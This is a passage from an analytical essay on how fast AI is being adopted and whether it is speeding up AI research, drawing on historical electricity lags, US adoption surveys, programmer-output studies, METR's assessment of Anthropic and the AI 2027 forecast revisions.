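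All these averages also leave out failures. Fink and colleagues deliberately chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. An invention that almost nobody took up would have no measurable lag, or an infinite one, so the average for inventions in general must be longer than 41 years. Choosing electricity as a precedent introduces the same bias. In 1890 nobody could be sure that it would transform manufacturing, and people call its slow start a delay only because the gains eventually came. A slow start for AI could also come before large gains, or it could be a sign that the gains will be small.

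An adoption lag ends at first use, so the biggest danger in using the 45-year average is treating it as confirmation of David's forty years. American factories probably started using electric motors in 1883, a year after Edison began selling power, so by this measure their lag was close to zero. David's forty years came afterwards, while factories that already had electricity learned to use it well. The shrinking adoption lag is therefore weak evidence that AI will raise productivity quickly, because a country can get a technology sooner without its companies reorganising any faster.

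*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* gives another reason to distinguish first use from later use. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the logistic curve no longer described a technology's spread once they measured how intensively people used it.

### Which causes of delay AI shares

Some of the causes of electricity's delay are clearly absent for AI. Factories could not use electricity without power stations, transmission lines and new motors. Most offices can use AI through the computers and internet connections they already have. Data centres take time to build, but one data centre can serve customers in many countries. Comin and Hobijn found that whether a country had adopted a technology's predecessors was among the most important influences on how quickly it adopted the technology itself. By that standard, AI has a large advantage over electricity in 1882.

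Improvements also reach AI users much faster. A factory that bought a motor in 1900 had to buy another to get a better one, whereas an AI company can give all its customers a better model on the same day. This should help, but David observed that constant innovation in personal computers stopped people from settling into efficient routines, because they kept having to learn new features that many of them never used. Similarly, a company that has spent six months checking how an AI model handles insurance claims may not want a replacement that makes different mistakes.

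Old equipment is also a smaller obstacle, though it hasn't disappeared. An accountancy firm doesn't have to tear down a building to use AI, but it may have old software, contracts that charge by the hour, and a career structure in which trainees learn by doing the simple work. New firms can avoid these problems, just as new factories could install unit drive from the start. The pace of change may depend on how quickly new firms take business from old ones. This could happen quickly in software or marketing but very slowly among hospitals and schools, where new competitors are rare.

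The delays most likely to recur with AI are those that came from people and institutions. David listed new skills, forms of organisation, regulations and habits among the things a general-purpose technology requires, and he thought these usually took decades to put in place. Law can matter as much as engineering, since cheap electricity in the 1910s depended partly on a change in who regulated the power companies. For AI, the equivalent might be a rule on whether a tax adviser may rely on a return that no human has checked. Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages of diffusion depend heavily on obstacles like this.

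But AI might be able to do some of the reorganising itself, unlike electric motors. The factories David studied had to wait while architects and engineers gained experience one building at a time. An AI system that had learned to redesign one insurer's claims process could apply what it learned to a thousand other insurers at once. If AI becomes good at this, it could do the work that was the main bottleneck in the 1900s.

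How much time this would save depends on how much of the delay ignorance caused. Crocker could list the benefits of electric drive in 1901, and Devine's evidence suggests that factories spent much of the next 20 years waiting for suitable machines, cheap power and a good time to replace old buildings. Better advice wouldn't have shortened those waits much. Adopting AI in office work involves fewer physical obstacles, so more of the remaining delay comes from a lack of know-how, which AI can supply, and a lack of permission, which it may not be able to get.

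The length of the delay also depends on the date from which it is counted. David started with the microprocessor, which gives computing a delay of about 25 years before the surge of the 1990s. Starting with the mainframes of the early 1950s would make it more than 40. Adding electricity's 40 years to 2017, the year of the transformer design, puts large gains from AI around 2057. But if AI is a late stage of computing, as Henry Farrell's account implies, the decades companies have already spent digitizing their records and procedures count toward the delay, and much of it may have passed.

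The wide range of economists' growth forecasts in the survey by Karger and colleagues suggests that they haven't settled how far the old pattern applies to AI. The histories of electricity and computing justify expecting some delay, especially where AI requires new buildings, new laws or the consent of people who stand to lose. For work already done on a computer, a delay of ten years or less would be consistent with what caused the earlier delays, and the histories don't justify assuming forty.

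## How fast AI is being taken into use

One survey found that by May 2026, 62% of American adults under 65 used generative AI, but that it assisted only about 6% of working hours. Event forecasters can cite the first figure to argue that AI is spreading at record speed, while people who expect decades of slow change can cite the second to argue that its spread has barely started.

### From users to working hours

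*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, reported the survey's first results. About 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 answered online in August 2024, and the economists weighted the answers to match the US population in age, education, occupation and other respects. They found that 39.4% of adults used generative AI. Of those with jobs, 28.0% used it for work, but only 10.6% used it every working day.

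Bick and his co-authors also asked how long people used AI on the days they used it, and estimated that it assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of all the hours Americans worked. To estimate the effect on productivity, they used the median result of five randomized studies, in which AI made people 25% more productive at a task. The same gain across all AI-assisted hours would raise labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. The economists warned that results from small studies may not hold for the whole economy. The estimate also depends on people spending the time they save on more work.

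The survey now runs every quarter. The table compares results from late 2024 with the newest ones. The figures come from two of the economists' data series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, and from the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

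| Measure (US, ages 18 to 64) | Late 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults who use generative AI | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours assisted by AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours saved by AI | 1.4% | 2.2% |

The current series starts at 44.6% of adults, compared with 39.4% in the 2024 paper, and its first figure for working hours is above the paper's entire range. Comparing the newest figures with the original ones will therefore overstate the growth.

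If the 39.2% of workers who used AI in a given week work average hours, they use it for about six and a half hours in a 40-hour week and save a little over two hours. They save about 20 minutes per hour of use, about the same as in late 2024. Total savings seem to have grown because people used AI for longer, even though the models improved a great deal over that period. But the survey could easily miss gains among the heaviest users, because its top answer is "more than 4" hours saved in a week. A programmer who saves 20 hours counts the same as one who saves five.

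These figures support very different forecasts. Suppose the share of hours took 21 months to rise from 4.1% to 6.3%. It will reach 50% in about 35 years if it keeps gaining the same number of percentage points a year, or in about ten if it follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. Two figures aren't enough to tell which is right. TechInformed reported a share of 5.2% for January and February 2026, so if the figures are comparable, half of the increase came in the latest quarter. That could be an acceleration or survey noise, which makes the trend harder to judge.

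Measuring how often people use AI gives an intermediate estimate of adoption. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that nearly 90% of people who use generative AI do so every week, but only about a quarter use it every day. That makes daily users roughly 15% of adults. Surveys of use at work conflict, with Gallup and Bick's team both finding a rise towards 50% and a survey by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues finding a fall.

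### Widespread but shallow

Since August 2025, the survey has also covered what people use AI for. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) took the ten most important tasks in each respondent's occupation from a government database, then asked which of these tasks the respondent did and which they regularly used AI for. Nearly 14,000 workers answered over four quarters.

The economists call this pattern "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but the share exceeded 70% in only one occupation in six. It didn't exceed 70% for any task, and it exceeded 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks. So people who do nearly the same work often differ in whether they use AI, and differences in what AI can do can't explain that.

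In some office jobs, workers use AI much less than its apparent abilities would suggest. Common measures of which jobs AI could affect predict that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use it, but Equitable Growth reports that only 16.8% did. Among receptionists and information clerks, 7.6% used it. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, compliance and limited technical skills may explain the low use. By contrast, 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI, about twice the predicted share. The economists think that people find more uses for AI when they have some freedom in how they work.

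They expect use to deepen, because people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. That may be only because enthusiasts started earlier. But workers whose jobs suit AI are also more likely to use it at home, which fits the idea that people apply what they learn in one setting to another. If that is right, today's limited use across many occupations is a base for faster growth later.

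### Firms and money

Estimates of AI adoption depend on whether they count firms or workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three surveys. The Census Bureau's survey found that about 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025. A second survey found that about 41% of workers used it for their jobs in November 2025. The third, a survey of senior business leaders, found that 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI, according to *Stanford AI Index 2026, LLM-assisted survey analysis, and AI adoption* (2026), a digest that covers the note.

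All three figures could be true. Suppose that 18 firms out of 100 use AI and have 80 employees each, while the other 82 have five each. The firms with AI then employ 78% of all workers, and if just over half of their staff use it, that makes 41% of all workers. But firm size is probably only part of the explanation. In 2024, Bick and his co-authors found that it explained far too little of the gap between adoption by firms and use by workers, and suspected that many people were using AI that their employer had never officially adopted. A firm can also count as an adopter even if it uses AI very little. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, 34% of firms said that a small share of their employees used AI tools regularly.

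The choice of measure can change which country is ahead. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* that the United States is ahead of Europe in surveys of workers but behind in surveys of firms. However, American firms were ahead of British and German ones in a survey of executives in seven countries, taken between May and July 2026 and reported by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. On balance, only 4% of firms in that survey expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years, so most further growth would have to come from firms that already use it.

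Spending has grown much faster than either users or hours. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the figure a year earlier. Some of that revenue may have been taken from rivals, so the increase may overstate the market's growth. Quarterly growth also slowed, from about 144% to about 47%. Four quarters of revenue at $17 billion each would equal roughly 0.2% of annual US GDP, and part of that revenue comes from other countries.

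AI agents may explain some of the difference between money and hours. A person can spend five minutes giving an agent a task that takes it all afternoon, and the survey measures only the person's own time. Computing per user was already growing before agents became common. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimated that the amount of text OpenAI's systems processed per user may have grown as much as 20-fold between late 2023 and late 2024. If agents do more of the work unattended, the share of working hours people spend using AI will become a worse measure of how intensively they use it.

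Technology companies' investment is larger still, but it reflects what they expect to sell rather than how much AI is used now. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $412 billion on capital investment in 2025, or about 1.3% of US GDP, according to TechInformed. For 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend up to $740 billion, according to figures Fortune published in October. A data centre that opens in 2028 adds to these totals years before anyone uses it.

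### The fastest adoption ever

Many people who say that AI has spread faster than any earlier technology cite a chart of how long products took to reach 100 million users. ChatGPT took about two months, while Instagram and Netflix took years.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls this the most misleading argument for rapid adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor object to comparing ChatGPT's early growth with that of other apps. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter were of little use until a person's friends had joined, Spotify was at first open only by invitation, and Netflix charged a subscription for a limited catalogue. ChatGPT was free and useful from the first day. Pokémon Go and Threads grew about as fast as ChatGPT, and Threads later proved something of a disappointment. More fundamentally, they say the chart can't show diffusion, because two months is too short for people to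 change how they work.

Their objection to the chart is convincing, but some of their evidence is weaker. They say that growth had slowed, since ChatGPT took a further year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. But growth soon sped up again. Epoch AI put the total at 500 million by April 2025, before the guide appeared, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives 1.2 billion weekly users.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. But elsewhere in the guide they say that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. People seem to have ignored the menu for choosing a model, and OpenAI removed that obstacle for everyone at once. Firms' working practices are unlikely to change that easily, but low use of a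 feature can be a poor guide to how long it will take to spread.

Epoch AI makes its own case for fast adoption without relying on the chart, by extending the trend in how quickly American households took up electricity, telephones, microwaves and other technologies. On that trend, a technology released in 2022 would take about 8 years to reach 10% of households and 10.5 years to reach 30%. Epoch estimates that 10% of the US population was using ChatGPT every week just under two years after its release, and 30% about six months later. Some of this lead is unsurprising, because Epoch is comparing people with households, and a free website with goods that cost money. Bick and his co-authors found that generative AI had spread about as fast at work as the personal computer did, so the record speed is mainly in use at home.

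Scott Alexander and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project answered that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. They also cited surveys in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year and 62% of programmers used AI to help them code.

The 76% figure for doctors doesn't support the argument, because it is a share of those who already used general-purpose language models. epocrates' *The expanding role of AI chatbots in clinical decision-making* (2024) reports a sample of 107 physicians, and the American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024) explains that only existing users could take part. The result is therefore much closer than it seems to the American Medical Association's survey, in which 12% of doctors said they asked chatbots for second opinions. If one doctor in six had been using such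 models at the time, 76% of them would be about 13% of all doctors.

However, Alexander was right about the direction when he said that all of these numbers were the lowest they would ever be. The AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* takes its figure from a 2026 survey of nearly 1,700 doctors. Professional use can include paperwork, so the new figure doesn't show how many doctors let AI influence a diagnosis.

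The legal figure's rise from 19% to 79% in a year would be astonishing if it were true of the whole profession. On a logistic curve, that pace means going from 10% to 90% in about 19 months. The problems with the doctors' survey are a reason to check who answered the legal one before relying on it. Programmers are Alexander's best example. Researchers can check programmers' use of AI against computer records as well as surveys, and can also count what programmers produce.

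### What programmers produce

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are sets of proposed code changes that a colleague usually reviews before they go into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, adjusting for changes in output over the same months among colleagues whose AI use did not change.

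Output hardly changed when the order went out, and the company came close to doubling it only in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, then kept rising as they gained practice. After strictly allowing for general trends, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 50% to AI. This figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The setting was also unusually favourable, with no limits on spending for AI tools, but the gain was still concentrated in newer parts of the code and barely appeared in the oldest.

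The extra code roughly doubled the number of pull requests per reviewer, and within months automated tools were reviewing more of them than people were. A growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Developers did not have to undo changes any more often than before, which is reassuring about obvious faults but less so about the risks of having fewer people who understand the codebase.

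Pull requests are a middle stage in making software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also measured the later stages, for more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows developers' output after they adopted all three generations of tool: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

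| What the developers produced | Output compared with no AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, the figure headlines quote for coding activity, but releases rose by only 30%. The economists also found that more new apps had appeared in four large marketplaces since mid-2025, but that total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or users need longer to find the good ones.

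Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that AI's output is a poor replacement for the human work at the next stage. A simple version of the standard formula gives the two inputs equal weight:

Y = (½·C⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here C is the code that AI helps produce, H is the human effort that turns it into a product, and the exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity. Both C and H start at 1. If H stays the same, raising C to 2.8 increases output by 24%, and even an infinite C would increase it by only 26%. Almost all further gains in output must then come from the human stage.

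Forecasters who expect slow diffusion can reasonably take this as support, because they predicted it would happen in the occupation that adopted AI fastest. But the limit lasts only as long as people do the later stages of the work. At He's company, automated review overtook human review within months, so one of those stages was already changing. Doubling a measure of output in ten months is also very fast compared with any earlier technology, even if some of the extra output never reached a customer.

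### Ability is not use

AI's ability to do paid work has improved far faster than any measure of its use. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent's score is the percentage of projects on which evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at first scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

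That is a sixteenfold increase in 13 months, but it doesn't mean that AI now does 41% of freelance work. The researchers choose the projects and hand them to the agent, so no client has to find it, trust it with confidential files or decide who pays when it fails. The score would be the same whether all freelancers' clients used AI or none did. Clients also have reason to hesitate because the best agent still falls short on most projects, and somebody has to work out which ones.

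The index is most useful alongside the adoption figures. The share of working hours assisted by AI rose by about half between late 2024 and mid-2026, so the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for has probably widened. Event forecasters can see that gap as change that has built up and could arrive quickly, while slow-diffusion forecasters see it as the delay they predicted.

### Productivity and jobs

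If AI saves 2.2% of working hours, some of that should appear in national productivity. In a February 2025 revision of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick and his co-authors estimated that the 1.4% saving of late 2024 could raise productivity by 1.1%. At the same ratio, a 2.2% saving would raise it by about 1.7%. Both figures describe the level of productivity, so only the difference between them counts as growth. That difference is about 0.6 percentage points over 18 months, which would add about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

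An addition of that size would matter greatly over a decade, but it is hard to detect in a year or two. In *AI Paradox*, a March review for the Bank of Canada, Brault, Yang and Haghighi (2026) found that productivity in most advanced economies was still growing by only about 1% a year, with little sign of AI's effect in the economy-wide figures. Studies of particular jobs show much larger effects, such as a 15% rise in problems solved per hour by customer-support staff. But consultants who used AI for tasks beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer, and manufacturers that adopted AI lost productivity at first, consistent with the J-curve.

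A comparison between industries by economists at the St. Louis Fed looks more encouraging. In industries where workers reported time savings one percentage point higher, productivity had grown 2.7 points faster relative to its pre-pandemic trend, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. But the correlation was 0.32, so time savings account for only about a tenth of the differences in productivity growth between industries. The effect is also suspiciously large, since saving 1% of working time should directly raise productivity by about 1%. Unless firms made very good use of the freed time, something else about those industries probably explains much of the rest. The economists say they have not shown cause and effect.

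The evidence on jobs is similar, with little change overall and one worrying exception. Brault and colleagues cite a study that found the mix of occupations in the United States broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, with no concentration of unemployment in the industries most exposed to AI. That period ended in August 2025, so the study doesn't measure the effect of the much more capable agents that followed. A March 2026 working paper from the Atlanta Fed, which TechInformed describes, also projected limited job losses overall in the near term.

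The exception is young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen tracked employment by age and occupation using records from the largest US payroll company. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer support, employment fell by 13% relative to other workers. Employment of older people in the same jobs kept growing. The decline was concentrated where firms used AI mainly to automate tasks, and was much milder where AI helped people do them. The cooling job market, which usually hurts new entrants first, wouldn't alone explain why the effect depended on how firms used AI. Most of the adjustment came from firms not hiring, so it wouldn't have shown up in a national count of layoffs.

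## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

An event forecast relies on a feedback loop that needs only one adopter, a company that uses AI to build better AI. Slow adoption among receptionists and medical secretaries is therefore weak evidence against the forecast, which depends most on how much AI speeds up research inside the leading AI companies. A forecaster can accept every figure in the adoption surveys and still expect a sharp break if that speed-up is large and growing, but loses the main reason to expect one if it is small and stays small.

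Until late 2026, outsiders had to rely mostly on AI users' own reports, which are a poor guide. In a survey by the evaluation organisation METR (2026), the median answer was that AI tools made people work 3 times as fast but made their work worth only 1.4 to 2 times as much. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) recounts a randomized trial in which METR found that open-source programmers took longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. A later METR study found a speed-up of 4% to 20%, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

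### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then looked much more closely at one company, studying Anthropic's research from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026 with a team equivalent to 2.5 full-time employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could turn down requests, and METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

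The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before then. The ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

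Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where someone can check the answer. Epoch AI, which found an earlier acceleration on such tasks, warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

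Anthropic's earlier progress was slow compared with other companies', so part of its acceleration may be catching up. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are misleading instead.

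A single good year can also look like a lasting speedup. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year, and one unusually good model adds another 9. The index grows 1.9 times as fast as usual that year, then returns to 10 points the next. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models fit this pattern, with a jump at a model called Mythos and little other change in the trend. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule out a one-time jump, because their scores continue along the steeper trend. That is a good reason to prefer METR's data to public scores, but these models add only a few months to a short record.

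### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as it stood in October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought other factors had probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. AI had not yet independently carried out any major, high-impact model-training task.

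The 80% deserves less confidence than the doubling, because progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI links the earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. They came from a new method of building AI, which sped up progress without needing AI to do the research. Another such method could have raised Anthropic's scores in 2026, and METR's reasons for thinking otherwise are mostly secret.

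METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Markus Brinsa (2026) complains that the public was given the conclusion without the evidence. Publishing everything might not have ended the argument, though. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers remained very unsure how to combine it.

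Anthropic's internal figures were close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a private version that gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for dramatically faster progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

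### What a doubling requires of researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers much more than twofold, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

AI progress comes partly from better software and partly from more computing power for training. If each normally supplies half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software progress must become three times as fast for AI progress overall to become twice as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If software normally supplies two-thirds of the growth, it must become 2.5 times as fast.

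Software progress depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, a standard economic formula makes software progress proportional to the square root of research work. Tripling the speed of software progress then requires nine times as much work, and Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 times after allowing for other assumptions. Faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so the work has to keep increasing to hold the new pace. Taking this into account, her very rough estimate is that ten times as much work is needed. In an informal poll, some Anthropic employees said that AI was making them 12 times as productive, but METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long.

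An estimate based on computer code is much lower. In July 2026, METR (2026) estimated how much an eightfold rise in code output would increase the overall output of Anthropic's researchers. If they used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, their overall output would rise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. METR reduced this to between 2.3 and 2.7 to allow for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code.

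With an input of 2.8, Cotra's formula implies that software progress is 1.7 times as fast as before. Total progress is then 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, depending on whether software normally accounts for half or two-thirds of it. That is within METR's range but well below its central estimate of two. AI's help may have grown a great deal between July and October, and researchers may also save time on work other than coding, which could explain the gap. Alternatively, the true acceleration may be smaller than two or owe less to AI than METR thinks.

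If METR is right about both the size and the cause of the speedup, the result weakens the objection that AI researchers would spend their time waiting for chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how METR reached this conclusion. We also can't tell from a doubled pace whether the feedback loop will sustain itself, because the accelerating and slowing versions of the model look almost the same in their first year.

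### Google DeepMind's different answer

In contrast to METR's assessment, published three weeks later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the first Gemini 4 model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. AI was automating some parts of the process, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) adds that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

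AI wrote over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, and the share of code changes in which AI did most of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. AI can therefore write almost all of the code without making research much faster.

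DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview with the *Financial Times* published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran without people.

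Kavukcuoglu's remarks are compatible with his company's report. AI that helps with debugging and tuning can help a company release four versions of a model sooner without making each generation better than the trend would predict. He also used "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that assists scientists, a much weaker sense of the term than AI that replaces them. He was also speaking several weeks after the report, whose figures on code stop in September.

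METR and Google could also both be right. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic has sped up and Google hasn't, which would fit the lower ratio METR found when it included other developers' models. Anthropic might use AI more effectively, or it might have had more catching up to do. The two findings would also nearly agree if the true speed-up at Anthropic is near the bottom of METR's range. An acceleration of 1.2 or 1.3 times is hard to detect in a year of noisy test scores, and Google could reasonably not call it significant.

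Neither finding is as solid as a forecaster would want, because Google assessed itself and the outsiders who assessed Anthropic could not publish their best evidence. Google's finding of steady progress is still important, because some people now treat the doubling at Anthropic as a fact about the whole industry.

### How the AI 2027 forecasts moved

*AI 2027* has an unusually public record of revision. When it came out in April 2025, the forecasters' own median dates were already later than those in the story. The table gives the main revisions since then.

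| When | Progress compared with the scenario | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | | Scenario: full automation of coding in March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher in August 2027 |
| Early 2026 | About 65% of the predicted pace | Median for full automation of coding: 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | 70% to 90% of the predicted pace | Median for full automation of coding: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
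| November 2026 | AI's effect on the speed of progress five months ahead | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |

The forecasters lengthened their timelines during 2025, and their grading of that year's predictions supported the change. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, the best model had scored 74.5% by mid-2025, against the scenario's forecast of 85%. OpenAI's sales were slightly higher than predicted, at a rate of about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. AI's contribution to research was lower than predicted, mainly because the forecasters had revised down their estimate of what it was at the start of 2025.

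The 65% figure depended on how the forecasters averaged their predictions. They first combined the predictions within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then combined the categories. Averaging all the predictions directly gave 75%, and taking the median gave 84%, but nearly half of the predictions concerned computing power, which the forecasters considered less informative. One of their charts had also contained an error. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete had grown at 66% of the pace shown in that chart, but was slightly ahead of the trajectory their model actually implied.

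By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were somewhat more confident because three forecasting methods gave similar dates. But METR's report surprised them less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress go 1.7 times as fast as before. (Crediting AI with 80% of a doubling gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Even Kokotajlo, whose version of their model was the fastest, had given a figure that high by November less than a 4% chance.

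All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given about even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

The forecasters checked the new date with several calculations. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line put the arrival of a superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated also gave late 2027, while employees' estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028. All of these calculations use figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasters also worked in a hurry and warned of possible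 modelling errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

The forecasters may have adjusted too far. When a result seems less than 4% likely and the measurement behind it is rough, the surprise is some reason to doubt the measurement. METR's own lower figure, 1.3, would put AI's contribution at only about 1.2. It was reasonable for the forecasters to conclude that their model had been wrong and look for the fault, but they couldn't firmly identify it.

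### What the revisions show about dated forecasts

The revisions show the advantage of giving dates and numbers. Anyone could check the scenario's predictions for 2025, and the forecasters published a spreadsheet showing where they had gone wrong. If the scenario had only said that AI would transform society over the coming decades, nobody could have calculated that progress was running at 65% of the predicted pace. The forecasters also moved their dates both earlier and later. If the dates had only moved later, as happened with many earlier predictions about technology, readers could have guessed the next revision and discounted the current date.

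The size of the revisions is more worrying. At the start of 2026, Lifland's median date for automated coding was in the early 2030s. By November, he expected AI to take over all AI research, a more demanding milestone, in 2027. A company planning a data centre or a government drafting a law, if relying on his forecasts, would have had to change its plans completely within a year. One report about one company caused most of the last change, so another report could reverse much of it.

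The grades were also a poor guide to what would come next. A score averaged over sales, test results and computing power was weak evidence of how fast research was moving inside the companies. By the forecasters' own figures, AI sped progress up to 1.2 times its normal speed in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November. The gain over normal speed therefore grew 3.5-fold in six months, from 0.2 to 0.7. When something grows that quickly, a forecaster can be behind in one grading and ahead in the next, and a small measurement error can move the date by many months.

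The new forecast at least has a date on which people can judge it. Unless AI companies or governments slow development substantially, the forecasters expect that in 2027 there will be an AI that a company would rather rely on than its best human researchers. If there isn't, they could blame a slowdown, but one large enough to explain the failure would be hard to hide.

### Other changes of mind

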